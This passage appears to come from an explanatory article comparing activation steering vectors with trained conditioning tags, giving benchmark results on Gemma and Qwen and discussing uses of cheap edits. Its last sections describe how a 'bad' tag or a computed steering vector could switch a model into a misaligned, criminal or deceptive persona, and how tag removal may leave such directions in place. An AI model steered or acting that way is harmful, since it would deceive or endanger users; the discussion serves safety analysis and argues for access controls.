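The edit is unstable in training if α is large and v changes quickly, and it hardly changes if both change slowly. Bao and colleagues work out how α and v should scale with n, the number of entries in an activation. They start α at a multiple of √n and the entries of v at about 1/√n, so that the entries of αv have a moderate size however large the model is. With n = 2,500, for example, √n is 50 and 1/√n is 0.02, so their product is 1. The learning rates scale in the same way, so if one is larger, the other has to be proportionally smaller. The remaining constants still need a search, but one search for each layer of a model is enough for all later vectors.

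They tested the method on AxBench, with 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. The best results came from training on pairs of responses, one expressing the concept and one ordinary. The table gives overall scores on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Vector at every token, strength chosen by search | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
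| Vector at every token, strength trained | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Prompt-only vector, strength trained | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The prompt-only vector did better than the others on all three models and slightly better than a prompt on two, but the prompt did much better on Gemma-2-9B. In a smaller experiment on where to edit, editing the first two and last two tokens of the prompt gave the best overall scores. Editing the whole prompt made the answers express the concept more strongly but lowered their quality.

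The difference in capability is much larger. The next table shows percent accuracy on a small version of GSM8K while the model is steered towards an unrelated concept.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector at every token | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Prompt-only vector | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

Steering at every token almost eliminated the models' ability to do arithmetic, lowering scores by 68 to 90 points across both ways of training the vectors. Prompt-only vectors lowered them by 18 to 29 points. The prompt is the fairer standard for a replacement, because asking a model to mention a bridge while it solves a maths problem is itself distracting. On Qwen, the prompt lowered the score by 3.6 points and the prompt-only vector by 17.8. Prompt-only vectors are therefore a big improvement over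 steering at every token, but not yet equivalent to the prompt.

The prompt-only vector also has a weakness on long prompts, as one would expect from an edit that works through attention. The maths prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, so the four edited tokens had to compete with many others for attention. On the two Gemma models, the prompt-only vector expressed its concept less successfully than the vector at every token, scoring 0.39 against 0.70 and 0.58 against 0.75. On Qwen it scored higher, with 1.08 against 0.90, but the written prompt reached 1.47. When users gave instructions meant to suppress the concept, vectors at every token were the most resistant and written prompts the least.

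Training on 72 examples per concept takes little compute. With 200 tokens per example and ten passes, it would cover 144,000 tokens, far fewer than the million assumed for distillation. But training a token's embedding on the same examples would take about as many operations, so the saving comes from using little data. It is an open question whether a metatoken could be trained on so few examples.

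### What a cheap equivalent would be good for

If edits matched trained conditions, a developer could try a condition as an edit before training a model on it. With Korbak and colleagues' model, computing 100 vectors and choosing their strengths at a fixed layer would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly a thousandth of one pretraining run. The developer could then train only the most promising conditions into the next model. The match needn't be exact, as long as conditions that work well as edits also tend to work well as tags. The main danger is that the developer would reject conditions that work poorly as edits but would work well as tags. Tan and colleagues found behaviours that their vectors could hardly steer, but a model might still learn tags for them.

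A developer can also adjust the strength of an edit continuously and change it in the middle of an answer. This advantage is limited, because a developer can also raise or lower the probability of a trained tag by any amount, and strong steering makes the text incoherent.

The third use is to inspect what a condition means. A developer who trains a "good" tag knows what the classifier rewarded but not what the model learned from it. If editing a few named features reproduced the tag's effect, the list of features would show whether "good" had come to include formality, blandness or agreement with the user. Dearnaley suggests starting instead with internal features that are active when the model is likely to emit a tag such as deceit, then changing them to see how the tag's probability responds. Partial success would also be useful. If the named features accounted for 80% of the divergence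 between the model with its tag and without it, the developer would know that 20% was still unexplained.

Replacing tags altogether would give up the warning that a banned tag's probability provides, so the developer would need a separate detector.

### An easy switch for bad behaviour

A condition that reliably produces good behaviour usually has a counterpart that produces bad behaviour. In the comments under Dearnaley's post, one reader worried that a bug or leaked weights could turn a model trained with "good" and "bad" tokens into a thoroughly misaligned one. Commenters also discussed the risk of a "waluigi switch", named after the forum's term for a model's tendency to flip from the character it should play to its evil opposite.

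Dearnaley agreed that it would be unwise to publish the weights of a model with a tag for criminality. He saw some value in switching on a specific bad behaviour in a well-isolated model, for example to test other safety measures. He suggested distilling the model before release into one that behaves as if the tag were permanently off. He thought some behaviours should be locked this way and others should remain adjustable. It is hard to decide which, because a model that can write a convincing criminal for a novel can also simulate one for other purposes.

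Edits that are easy to compute would make this problem worse. A tag has to be trained, so a developer can leave it out or remove it before release, but anyone with the weights can compute a steering vector. Nadaf's experiments suggest that a model may contain the structure for a harmful persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Distilling a tag away might then leave the underlying directions in place, and a developer would have to check for them separately.

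When people can use a model only through a company's servers, the risk depends on who controls the edits. Software that accepts a different vector with each request is convenient for research, but a company that offered this option to its users would let them change the model in ways its safety tests never covered. Bao and colleagues warn that people could use their method to steer models towards harmful or deceptive behaviour, and *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* calls for access controls wherever steering is deployed.
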